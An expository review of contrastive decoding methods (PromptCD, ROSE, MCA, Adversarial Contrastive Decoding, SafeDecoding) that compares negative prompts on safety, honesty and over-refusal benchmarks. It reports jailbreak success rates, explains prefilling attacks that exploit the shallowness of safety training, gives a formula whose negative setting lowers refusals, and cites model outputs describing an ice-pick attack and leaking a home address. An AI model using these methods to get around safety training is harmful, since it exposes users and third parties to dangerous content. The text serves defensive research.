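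The remaining benchmark that used the default prompt this way measures how far statements about a persona shift a model's answers on politics, ethics, personality and risk. With a single statement, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.60 to 0.73 at α = 2, and every other model improved too. Dong and colleagues suggest that the contrast makes one statement as effective as several examples. However, all five models scored lower with one statement and the contrast than with five statements and no contrast.

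### A default prompt or an explicit negative prompt

The last of the five benchmarks, OffTopicEval, gives the model a restricted role, such as medical assistant, and tests whether it answers questions within that role and refuses the rest. Dong and colleagues used 2,100 questions across 21 roles. Some off-topic questions were adversarial, meaning they were worded to trick the model into answering.

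The negative side was either the default prompt or an explicit prompt describing the fault: "You are an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". Each cell below gives three percentages, for no contrast, the default prompt at α = 2, and the explicit prompt at α = 2.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Adversarial off-topic questions refused |
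|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 25.1 / 76.1 | 65.5 / 86.0 / 54.2 | 35.1 / 62.2 / 24.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 / 75.0 / 92.9 | 33.1 / 59.2 / 46.5 | 44.7 / 67.3 / 35.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 / 73.1 / 93.6 | 51.9 / 78.6 / 64.6 | 17.7 / 43.2 / 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 / 43.9 / 97.1 | 17.9 / 80.7 / 55.3 | 1.4 / 30.4 / 3.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 / 61.0 / 93.8 | 50.3 / 77.2 / 54.0 | 13.5 / 29.9 / 12.6 |

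With the default prompt as the negative side, Llama's refusals of off-topic questions rose by 63 points, but it also refused more than half of the legitimate ones. With the explicit prompt instead, off-topic refusals rose by 37 points, and Llama still accepted 97% of legitimate questions. The model, role and strength were the same in both cases.

Dong and colleagues' description of these results differs from their tables in two important places. With the default prompt, acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models, as they acknowledge later in the paper, but they first write that it "remains stable or even increases". The explicit prompt led to fewer refusals of adversarial questions than the default prompt in every model, and fewer than using no contrast in four of the five, yet they write that its advantage is particularly clear on these questions. The text would therefore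 mislead a developer worried about users who try to trick the model.

The 45-percentage-point rise in refusals given in the abstract matches the result for Llama with the explicit prompt at α = 3, where the model accepted 96% of legitimate questions.

The benchmark's overall score can also obscure how many legitimate questions a model rejects. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. At α = 2, Llama rejected most legitimate questions with the default prompt, yet it scored 49.0 with that prompt and 45.2 with the explicit one.

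The general rule suggests why the default prompt causes so many wrong refusals, since it can turn a slight readiness to refuse into an actual refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that a legitimate medical question has a 20% chance of being refused under the role prompt, which mentions refusing, and a 2% chance under the default prompt, which does not. The odds of refusal are then 0.25 under the role prompt and about 0.02 under the default, a ratio of roughly 12. At α = 1 the odds become 0.25 × 12, or about 3 to 1 in favour of refusing, whereas with the role prompt alone the model would probably have answered.

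The better result with the explicit prompt is harder to explain. A prompt that calls for too much help should make refusals even rarer than the default prompt does. That would widen the difference and produce more refusals, but the tables show fewer. The explicit prompt probably led to predictions closer to the role prompt's, perhaps because both prompts mention a role, but Dong and colleagues do not test this. Their result is good evidence that the choice of negative prompt matters, but it is less useful as a guide to writing one.

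They recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still fails to follow the prompt. The instruction-following results support that range. On OffTopicEval, however, the default prompt cut Llama's acceptance of legitimate questions to 73% at α = 1, so even a moderate strength needs testing on requests the model should accept.

### When the wanted token comes second

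PromptCD uses two opposing instructions, one for the wanted behaviour and one against it. Bi and colleagues developed it after examining how an ordinary prompt changes the logits. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat passages containing false facts, such as the claim that the official language of France is English, and asked questions about them. The model had already learned the true answers, so a false answer should show that it relied on the passage rather than its memory.

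Adding the false fact to the prompt often raised the logit of the passage's answer considerably without making it the top token. For a question about the official language of one Frenchman's country, the logit for "English" rose from 12.211 to 17.062, while the logit for "French" fell from 19.266 to 17.578. "French" was still ahead by 0.516, so greedy decoding would output "French".

A contrast can use the size of that change. As an illustration, take the logits after the prompt as the positive side and those before it as the negative side. At α = 1 the general rule gives

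French: 17.578 + (17.578 − 19.266) = 15.890

English: 17.062 + (17.062 − 12.211) = 21.913

The logit for "English" is now about 6 higher than the logit for "French", which makes "English" roughly 400 times as likely. PromptCD itself would subtract the logits produced under a prompt that tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, so the numbers would differ.

The same calculation works for the other two failures that Bi and colleagues list. The last column gives the strength at which the passage's answer would overtake the answer from memory.

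| Answer from memory / from the passage | Lead of the memory answer before the prompt | Lead after the prompt | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French / English | 7.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Europe / Australia | 13.66 | 4.64 | 0.51 |
| Spanish / Arabic | 2.00 | 1.29 | 1.83 |

"Arabic" was the closest to winning before the prompt, but it needs by far the strongest contrast because the prompt hardly changed the gap.

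### PromptCD's results on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Bi and colleagues score each token by log p+ − 0.5 log p−, which corresponds to α = 1 with a built-in temperature of 2. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Helpfulness was measured by how often a model's answer followed a passage that contradicted the model's memory. The table gives the percentages for Natural Questions, one of three datasets. The middle column uses whichever of two existing prompts for this purpose worked better.

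| Model | No special prompt | Better ordinary prompt | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 43.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.9 | 74.4 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.2 | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 |

Bi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 62.64% on this dataset over using no special prompt, or about 30 percentage points. Most of that gain was available from prompting alone, because the average improvement over the better ordinary prompt is about 5 points. Llama-3 did slightly worse than with that prompt.

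PromptCD had a clearer advantage in suppressing answers from memory. On the same dataset, such answers fell to between 4% and 14%, compared with 15% to 21% for the ordinary prompt that did better on this measure. This fits the method, because the negative prompt is an instruction to answer from memory.

The test for honesty was TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. On its strictest multiple-choice measure, Llama-2's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 42.6% and Qwen's from 46.9% to 55.0%. When the models wrote longer answers, factual precision, as judged by a small OpenAI model, rose by less, from 33.2 to 36.6 for Llama-2 and from 29.6 to 34.3 for Qwen.

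The largest gains were in harmlessness. SafeEdit combines harmful requests with adversarial prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The share of safe responses to these attacks rose from 41% to 97% for Llama-2, from 12% to 95% for Llama-3 and from 18% to 76% for Qwen, but only from 10% to 39% for Mistral. A classifier labeled the responses as safe or unsafe, and the benchmark contains no harmless requests to check for over-refusal. That check would be useful because Llama-3.1 rejected legitimate questions in the work of Dong and colleagues. An automatic measure of fluency also fell for three of the four models, with the largest drop for Qwen, from 8.0 to 6.4.

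None of the three sets of results includes PromptCD's positive prompt without the subtraction (α = 0). The two existing prompts are a rough substitute on helpfulness, but there is no prompt-only comparison on harmlessness, so an instruction to be safe might account for much of the rise by itself.

Bi and colleagues varied the strength on Llama-2, using coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to α = 0.25, 1 and 4. The middle value was best for all three aims. Helpfulness averaged 77.3, 78.9 and 70.5 at the three strengths, and honesty averaged 39.6, 46.8 and 44.9. Dong and colleagues likewise found that instruction following peaked at a moderate strength.

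The plausibility cutoff was essential. To test whether the output still made sense, Bi and colleagues measured the share of outputs that contained either the passage's answer or the one from memory. With the cutoff, the share for Llama-2 was 78%, almost the same as without any contrast. Removing the cutoff lowered it to 31%, and lowered the shares for the other three models to between 50% and 62%. The built-in temperature may have made the drop worse if the program sampled tokens at random.

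The contrast also made each token take 1.65 to 1.8 times as long to generate.

### Weighting several aims at once

Dong and colleagues, like Bi and colleagues, wrote their prompts by hand for one behaviour at a time. An earlier method, MCA (multi-objective contrastive alignment), derives its prompts from scored answers and combines several contrasts. Fu, Hou and colleagues (*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, 2024) designed it for conflicting aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores for these two were negatively correlated in answers from the small model Phi-2, at −0.51 on one dataset and −0.61 on another.

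For each aim, MCA requires a reward model, a separate model that scores answers numerically. To build the prompts, Fu and colleagues started with four answers to a question and ranked them by score. They showed the better two to a language model as examples and asked for another answer, then did the same with the worse two. They kept the two best and two worst of the enlarged set and repeated the process for three rounds. For a question about investing in an American retirement plan, the top score rose from 3.44 to 6.54 and the bottom score fell from 0.93 to −0.51.

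They then chose two questions with especially wide gaps between the best and worst answers. A commercial language model compared the answers and wrote instructions that would encourage good answers and instructions that would encourage bad ones. These became the expert prompt and the adversarial prompt, the positive and negative sides of the contrast.

Prompts derived this way also carry over the reward model's biases. Over successive rounds, the highest-scoring answers became longer and the correlation between length and the helpfulness score rose sharply, so Fu and colleagues stopped after the third. The resulting helpfulness prompt includes instructions to give detailed explanations, offer extra resources and answer likely follow-up questions, so contrasting it with the other prompt partly amplifies length.

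For one dataset, the helpfulness, harmlessness and humour contrasts all use the same adversarial prompt, which instructs the model to give minimal, monotone answers that encourage crime. Subtracting it in the helpfulness contrast also moves the model away from encouraging crime, and subtracting it in the harmlessness contrast also favours longer answers. This overlap makes it harder to adjust one aim independently.

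To combine two aims, MCA gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores tokens by

new probability ∝ w₁ × (p₁+ ÷ p₁−) + w₂ × (p₂+ ÷ p₂−)

The numbers 1 and 2 mark the two aims. With a single aim, this ranks tokens by their log-ratio, as Li and colleagues did. Fu and colleagues apply the same plausibility cutoff. The weights set the balance between the aims but not the overall strength.

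MCA adds the quotients rather than the logits, so a strong preference for a token under one aim can outweigh an equally strong preference against it under another. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights. One token has a quotient of 9 for helpfulness and 1/9 for harmlessness, and another has a quotient of 2 for both. MCA scores them 4.6 and 2, so the first token ranks higher despite its low harmlessness quotient. Averaging the log-ratios instead would multiply each token's quotients and take the square root, giving 1 and 2, so the second token would rank higher.

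Two of the paper's examples show how the weights change a model's replies. In the first, a user asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick. With a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, Llama-2-7b replied only "Hi there", which is safe but useless. With 0.9 on helpfulness, it described how to attack someone. With equal weights, it mixed warnings with a suggestion to learn from online videos. In the second, a user asked for a baseball player's home address. A fine-tuned version of Phi-2 named only the state when harmlessness had a weight of 0.9, but gave a street address when the weights were equal.

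Changing the weights moved the average scores on the test questions along a curve, with helpfulness rising as harmlessness fell. Fu and colleagues compared this curve with one from a version that combined the expert prompts without subtracting anything. For Phi-2, the full method gave a better trade-off along the whole curve, which is direct evidence that subtraction improves on the prompts alone. A version that replaced the derived prompts with a single keyword for each aim also did worse than the full method.

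When used for one aim at a time, MCA raised the helpfulness score of the original Llama-2-7b from 0.47 to 1.03 on one dataset and its harmlessness score from −0.17 to −0.03. On a version that reinforcement learning had already trained towards each aim, MCA raised these scores by only 0.18 and 0.03. On the other dataset, it lowered the trained model's helpfulness score from 2.18 to 2.05.

Reward models guided the writing of the prompts and graded the results, but they agree with human preferences only 73% to 78% of the time. Part of the improvement could therefore come from features these models happen to reward, such as length. Fu and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion weights and did not have people rate the answers.

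## How the choice of negative prompt changes the result

A developer who wants a model to follow a safety prompt more closely can choose from many negative prompts. The simplest option is to use no system prompt. Others are random words, the safety prompt with its key words replaced by their opposites, or a hand-written request for the unwanted behaviour. A developer can also train a negative prompt, using an optimiser to search for the one that brings out that behaviour most strongly.

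### What the subtraction leaves

If the negative side has no prompt, the difference between the two sides includes every effect of the positive prompt, even incidental ones such as the effects of its length and of having a system prompt at all. A negative prompt made of random words of similar length should cancel the effect of merely having a prompt. A negative prompt that changes only the key words of the positive prompt also keeps its sentence structure, so the difference should come mostly from those words.

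A hand-written negative prompt that asks for the opposite behaviour matches the positive prompt less closely, but it should make the unwanted behaviour much more likely, so there is more to subtract. In Bi and colleagues' tests with false passages, for example, telling the model to answer from memory raised the probability of the remembered answer and hardly changed the probability of the passage's answer. An optimised prompt should have an even stronger effect, although it is hard to tell what else it changes.

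### Noisy and opposite instructions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, compared four negative prompts on 119 language tasks absent from the models' training, such as rewriting questions and judging whether an argument makes sense. In each negative prompt, they kept the task's input and changed only the instruction. They deleted some of its words and shuffled the rest, removed it completely, replaced it with one random word, or replaced it with an order to always answer with the opposite of what the user asks.

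They subtracted 0.3 times the negative logits, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.43, and always took the top token. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Model | No contrast | Shuffled | No instruction | Random word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770 million weights | 41.10 | 41.68 | 41.79 | 41.77 | 42.21 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 45.36 | 46.37 | 46.35 | 46.46 | 46.69 |
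| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 46.01 | 46.98 | 47.29 | 47.26 | 47.43 |
| OpenSNI, 7 billion | 48.05 | 48.46 | 49.04 | 49.00 | 49.47 |

The opposite instruction gave the largest gain on all four models, but removing the instruction gave between 62% and 90% of that gain. A single random word worked about as well as no instruction, which is unsurprising because the two prompts are almost the same. Using 100 random words instead of one lowered the scores of the two smaller Tk-Instruct models by about 0.4 points.

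Kim and colleagues write that the opposite instruction "consistently" gives the largest gains, but their further tests support this less clearly. On a different collection of tasks, the opposite instruction raised the smallest model's score only from 43.25 to 43.42, while a negative prompt with no instruction raised it to 44.57. On T0, a model with 3 billion weights, all the alternatives they tried scored within 0.2 points of each other.

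The subtraction can amplify an instruction's example words along with the rest of the instruction when those words appear only in the positive prompt. One task asked the model to fill a blank with one of two objects from a sentence, and its instruction gave "trophy" and "suitcase" as examples. The sentence was about a patient whose doctor recommended more carbohydrates and exercise. Without a contrast, OpenSNI wrongly answered "diet". When the negative prompt was the opposite instruction, without the example words, it answered "trophy". On this category of task, OpenSNI's score fell from 51.8 to about 43 with each of the four negative prompts.

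The gains also depended on always choosing the top-scoring token. When Kim and colleagues sampled at random instead, using a negative prompt with no instruction lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 43.17 to 41.61, which fits the temperature of about 1.4 built into their formula.

### Four reverse prompts for safety

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, used the same subtraction to make chatbots safer. Their positive prompt was the standard Llama 2 system prompt, which asks for helpful, honest and harmless answers. On Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, they compared four negative sides:

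- no system prompt;
- a nonsense prompt about a juggler, which ChatGPT wrote by replacing the original's words;
- the original prompt with its key words turned into their opposites;
- a hand-written prompt for an assistant that must obey every command.

The tests were multiple-choice. CValues has 1,712 questions on responsible behaviour, and SafetyBench has 11,435 on topics such as illegal activity, health and privacy. The default coefficient for multiple-choice tests was 0.7, or α ≈ 2.3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

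| Negative side | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 68.80 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 61.80 |
| No prompt | 71.42 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 60.04 |
| Random words | 71.72 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.57 |
| Opposite key words | 72.14 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 63.11 |
| Hand-written opposite | 72.49 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 63.60 |

Contrasting against an empty negative prompt was worse on average than using no contrast at all. A nonsense negative prompt, unrelated to safety, did 2.5 points better than the empty one, and the hand-written opposite added only one more point. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having prompts of similar form on both sides, which cancels their incidental effects. Kim and colleagues' single random word could not cancel these effects, and it showed no such advantage.

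In the table reported by Zhong and colleagues, using random words as the reverse prompt made no difference on the Chinese SafetyBench questions and slightly lowered accuracy on the English ones, compared with ordinary decoding. These results don't support their statement that all their reverse prompts were consistently and significantly better than ordinary decoding.

For free-text answers, they tested only the hand-written opposite, at α = 1. On DangerousQA, a set of 200 harmful questions, this prompt raised the share of harmless answers from 69% to 76.5% for Alpaca-7B and from 71.5% to 85% for Alpaca-13B. The exact wording seemed to matter little, since all eight of ChatGPT's rewordings improved Vicuna-7B's accuracy on CValues by a similar amount.

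### Prompts found by optimisation

In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained both prompts instead of writing them. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, uses soft prompts. A model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a soft prompt is made of embeddings that don't come from words. Training can therefore adjust the numbers directly while the model's weights stay fixed.

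ChatGPT supplied 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests. A version of Llama 2 without safety training answered each one under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt, which gave 600 pairs of requests and responses. ChatGPT then labelled each response as a refusal or an acceptance. The loss for the safe prompt, which training tries to reduce, has three parts:

- For refusals of unsafe requests, it is −log p for each token, where p is the token's probability, so training makes these refusals more likely.
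- For accepted unsafe requests, it is −log(1 − p), so training makes these answers less likely.
- For safe requests, it is −log p again, which discourages the prompt from causing needless refusals.

The loss for the adversarial prompt swaps refusals and acceptances in the first two parts and keeps the last part unchanged, so both prompts learn to give the same answers to safe requests. If they learned this perfectly, their predictions would cancel on those requests and the contrast would have no effect there. Hand-written opposite prompts are not trained to agree on safe requests, so the contrast can change those answers too.

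Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, that training took less than three minutes per model. They tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks, with α set to 1 and the top token always chosen. The table shows the average percentage of answers that ChatGPT judged harmless. The two middle columns use a hand-written safe prompt on the positive side.

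| Model | Safe prompt alone | Against no prompt | Against hand-written opposite | Both prompts optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
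| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

The models that were least safe to begin with gained the most. Two models with thorough safety training, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already gave harmless answers to 98% to 100% of the requests, so the contrast had almost nothing to improve. On 100 ordinary requests, the contrast caused little loss of quality in the two uncensored Llama models, but Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%.

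Both prompts change in the last column, so some of its lead may come from a better positive prompt. A further experiment on the two uncensored models helps separate the effects of the two prompts. Its results are averages over three of the benchmarks.

| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written safe | None | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| Hand-written safe | Hand-written opposite | 82.3 | 86.0 |
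| Hand-written safe | Optimised adversarial | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| Optimised safe | None | 79.3 | 97.3 |
| Optimised safe | Hand-written opposite | 88.0 | 97.7 |
| Optimised safe | Optimised adversarial | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| None | Optimised adversarial | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The best negative prompt depended on the positive one. With the hand-written safe prompt, an empty negative prompt gave the highest harmless rate on both models, higher than even the optimised adversarial prompt. With the optimised safe prompt, the adversarial prompt was best. Each rate is based on 300 answers, so gaps of a few points could be chance, but the 15-point gap on Llama-2 between the best and worst negative prompts with the optimised safe prompt is too large to be chance.

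The last row shows that a strong negative prompt can't replace a good positive one. Zhang and colleagues reason that the model is unsafe under both prompts, which leaves little contrast between them.

### Why the two safety studies disagree

Zhong and colleagues got the weakest results when the negative side had no prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues got slightly better results that way than with a hand-written opposite. The difference in Zhang and colleagues' results is 33 answers out of 3,500, and 21 of those come from Bloom-7B on DangerousQA. Their paper understates the difference because it gives the hand-written opposite an average of 0.894 on the Malicious Instruct benchmark, when the seven models' results average 0.849. With the corrected average, using no prompt does better on four of the five benchmarks.

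The bigger disagreement is over whether using no prompt as the contrast helps at all. It raised the average harmless rate by 14 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it lowered Alpaca-7B's SafetyBench score by 3 to 5 points.

The two comparisons share no models. Both use the Llama 2 system prompt as the positive prompt, though Zhang and colleagues leave out its second paragraph, on false information. The negative prompts differ. Zhang and colleagues' version swaps key words and adds an order to follow any instruction. The strengths also differ, with α = 1 in one comparison and about 2.3 in the other.

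The judge is a less likely cause. Zhong and colleagues marked multiple-choice answers against a key, so their ranking of the four prompts didn't depend on a judge. For free text, both groups used ChatGPT as the judge, and Zhong and colleagues found that its verdicts on one model's answers nearly matched human verdicts. A judge that checks only for harm would probably rate a garbled reply as harmless, which could make a contrastive method look better than it is. But it's not clear why that would favour one negative prompt over another.

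The kind of test offers a better explanation. Zhong and colleagues also ran Alpaca-7B with and without its safety prompt, using ordinary decoding:

| Prompt | DangerousQA, harmless answers | CValues accuracy | SafetyBench accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 69.0% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| No prompt | 25.0% | 65.8% | 59.9% |
| Hand-written opposite | 24.0% | 64.1% | not reported |

On free-text questions, removing the safety prompt made the model about as unsafe as reversing it. An empty prompt should therefore work well as the negative side on such questions, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. On SafetyBench, the safety prompt barely changed accuracy, so the two sides probably differed mostly in incidental effects, which a large α then amplified. The CValues results fit this pattern too, since the safety prompt raised accuracy by 3 points and contrasting with no prompt raised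 it by a further 2.6.

Neither study tested all four of ROSE's negative sides on free-text requests with the same model and strength, a comparison that would settle the matter. The explanation also doesn't account for why, in Zhang and colleagues' results, the hand-written opposite did better on both Guanaco models and worse on both uncensored Llamas.

### Does a worse prompt make a better contrast?

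Kim et al. and Zhong et al. both found a strong correlation between the damage a negative prompt does when used alone and the benefit of subtracting it. This suggests looking for the most damaging prompt, and Zhang et al. draw a similar lesson from their optimised prompts. However, their results with the hand-written safe prompt contradict it, because an empty negative prompt worked better than the adversarial one.

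An experiment on reasoning is even harder to reconcile with that advice. Yang and colleagues, who append "OUTPUT ERROR" to the negative side's text, found that a meaningless word such as "apple" also improved on ordinary decoding, though by less. So did a positive prompt, which should have made the negative side better and the contrast harmful. They don't explain why. Perhaps any interruption makes the model's predictions depend less on the preceding reasoning, so subtracting them strengthens this dependence. If so, the meaning of the negative prompt explains only part of its effect.

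### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are old and small. Tk-Instruct, T0, Bloom, Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco date from 2021 to 2023, and the newest model in even the 2026 paper is Llama 3, from 2024. No model in the tables above has more than 13 billion weights. Many had little or no safety training, so a negative prompt has far more room to improve them than it would a current chatbot.

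*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared negative prompts on six newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The models answered questions about a passage. In two of the five tests, the passage contained false information that the models were supposed to follow. The negative prompt left out the passage, replaced it with one from another question, or included an instruction to ignore it. All three used the general rule, each with a strength chosen on separate examples.

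| Test | No contrast | No passage | Random passage | "Ignore the passage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (false passages) | 56.9 | 62.4 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| FaithEval (false passages) | 63.6 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 67.8 |
| NQ-Original | 76.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| SQuAD | 84.5 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Mean of the two groups | 67.5 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |

The negative prompts have nearly equal mean scores, but their ranking changes from test to test. The explicit instruction was best on NQ-Swap but almost 6 points behind the no-passage prompt on FaithEval. FaithEval is multiple-choice, so omitting the passage from the negative prompt can work well in that format when the passage has a large effect on the answer.

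Removing the passage from the negative prompt corrected 22.0% of errors on false passages, more than any other choice, but it also turned the largest share of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, 12.2%. For the instruction to ignore the passage, these figures were 19.2% and 8.7%. Because removing the passage shortens the negative prompt, it required only 1.18 times as many tokens as plain sampling, compared with about twice as many for the alternatives.

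Lee and colleagues combine these negatives. Their program keeps an ordinary answer if it appears in the passage. If not, it tries a contrast with no passage and then, if necessary, one with the instruction. It also rejects replacements that repeat the model's answer from memory. The combined method raised the mean to 74.9, and leaving out either contrast lowered the scores on both kinds of passage.

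### Whether a good contrast carries over to another model

The training data for an optimised prompt seems to transfer well between models. Zhao and colleagues trained prompts for the two uncensored Llama models on responses from three models, and harmless rates stayed between 90% and 100% whichever model had written the responses. They still had to train the prompts separately for each model.

The benefit of a given kind of contrast carries over less reliably. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, which tested three models that answer questions about recordings. They built the negative side by removing the recording, adding noise to it, telling the model to ignore it, or reading a prediction from an earlier layer of the network. The table gives accuracy on SAKURA, which tests recognition of emotions, languages and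 other features, and on MMAU, which requires more reasoning.

| Model and test | No contrast | No audio | Noisy audio | "Ignore audio" | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, SAKURA | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 67.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
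| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAU | 62.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 |

Removing the audio from the negative prompt raised Qwen2.5-Omni's SAKURA score by 13.1 points but lowered DeSTA2.5-Audio's MMAU score by 2.9. Each method used the same settings for every model, so its results can be compared fairly between models. Comparisons between methods are less reliable because their setups differed. For example, only the noise and earlier-layer versions had a plausibility cutoff, and the "ignore audio" contrast applied only to uncertain tokens.

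Lin and colleagues traced the differences to the kinds of mistakes each model made. About two thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors were guesses, refusals or false claims that there was no recording. Without audio, the model tends to open with words such as "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtracting that prediction makes these replies less likely. Contrasting with missing or noisy audio corrected 41% of the false claims and 34% of the guesses and refusals, but only about 20% of confident errors. The other two models made mostly confident errors, with faulty reasoning (DeSTA2.5-Audio) or no reasoning at all (Audio Flamingo 3).

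Some replies falsely claimed that there was no recording. When removing the audio from the negative prompt changed the first token of such a reply, the new answer was correct 56% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the first token stayed the same. For errors based on faulty reasoning, the rates were 23.6% and 22.6%, so changing the first token made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues recommend sorting a sample of a model's mistakes by type before adding a second pass at every token.

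## Raising and lowering refusals

A chatbot can answer a dangerous request, often because of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safety training). It can also make the opposite mistake, called over-refusal, and refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, it may refuse to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, because of the word "kill". A developer can address either mistake with the same contrast, by adding the difference or subtracting it.

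### Why the first tokens matter

According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), the predictions of safety-trained models differ from those of their base models almost only in the first few tokens of an answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the tendency of refusals to continue once they have begun. Because the later tokens are already likely, there is little for training to correct in them, and it mostly changes the start of the refusal.

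This also means that an attacker who controls the opening of an answer can bypass much of the training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025), attacks that supplied the first ten tokens succeeded on 33% of harmful requests to Llama-2-7b-chat and 68% of those to Vicuna-7B.

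### One difference, two directions

To find the direction that leads towards refusal, a developer runs the model on the same request with a system prompt that stresses safety and with a plain one. Subtracting the plain logits from the safety-prompted ones gives a difference that is usually positive for "Sorry" and negative for "Sure". The developer can then apply any multiple s of it:

new logits = plain logits + s × (safety-prompted logits − plain logits)

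Values of s above 1 push the model further towards refusal than the safety prompt does. This corresponds to the general rule with α = s − 1. Values of s below 0 push the model away from refusal. In that case, the plain output is the positive side, the safety-prompted output is the negative side, and α = −s.

In the earlier example, adding the difference at α = 1 raises "Sorry" to 79.5%. Subtracting it at α = 1 lowers "Sorry" from 10% in the plain output to 1.8% and raises "Sure" from 80% to 91%.

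However, this direction may not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate on harmless requests that looked harmful also rose above 20%. Lu and colleagues estimated how much training on one prompt changes a model's predictions for another. This influence was strong between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

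### Adding refusals with SafeDecoding

ROSE, which uses reverse prompts, adds the difference between a model's predictions under two prompts. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead add the difference between two models' predictions. They noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely opening, words such as "Sorry" remain among the model's top candidates, so a contrast can amplify them.

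The positive side is an expert model, a copy of the original fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues wrote 36 such requests, had the original model answer each twice, and kept the answers that GPT-4 judged to be clear refusals. Fine-tuning on these took less than a minute. Using the model's own refusals keeps the expert's wording close to the original's, which makes their predictions easier to combine.

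For each of the first two tokens, the program goes down both models' ranked lists until it finds at least five tokens that they share. It scores each shared token by

original probability + 3 × (expert probability − original probability)

and takes the highest. The original model then writes the rest of the answer alone. Counted from the expert's side, the coefficient of 3 corresponds to a strength of 2, but the method combines probabilities, so its effect differs from that of the general rule at α = 2.

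The table gives results for Vicuna-7B. The first four rows show how often different jailbreaks succeeded, and MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Test | No defence | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

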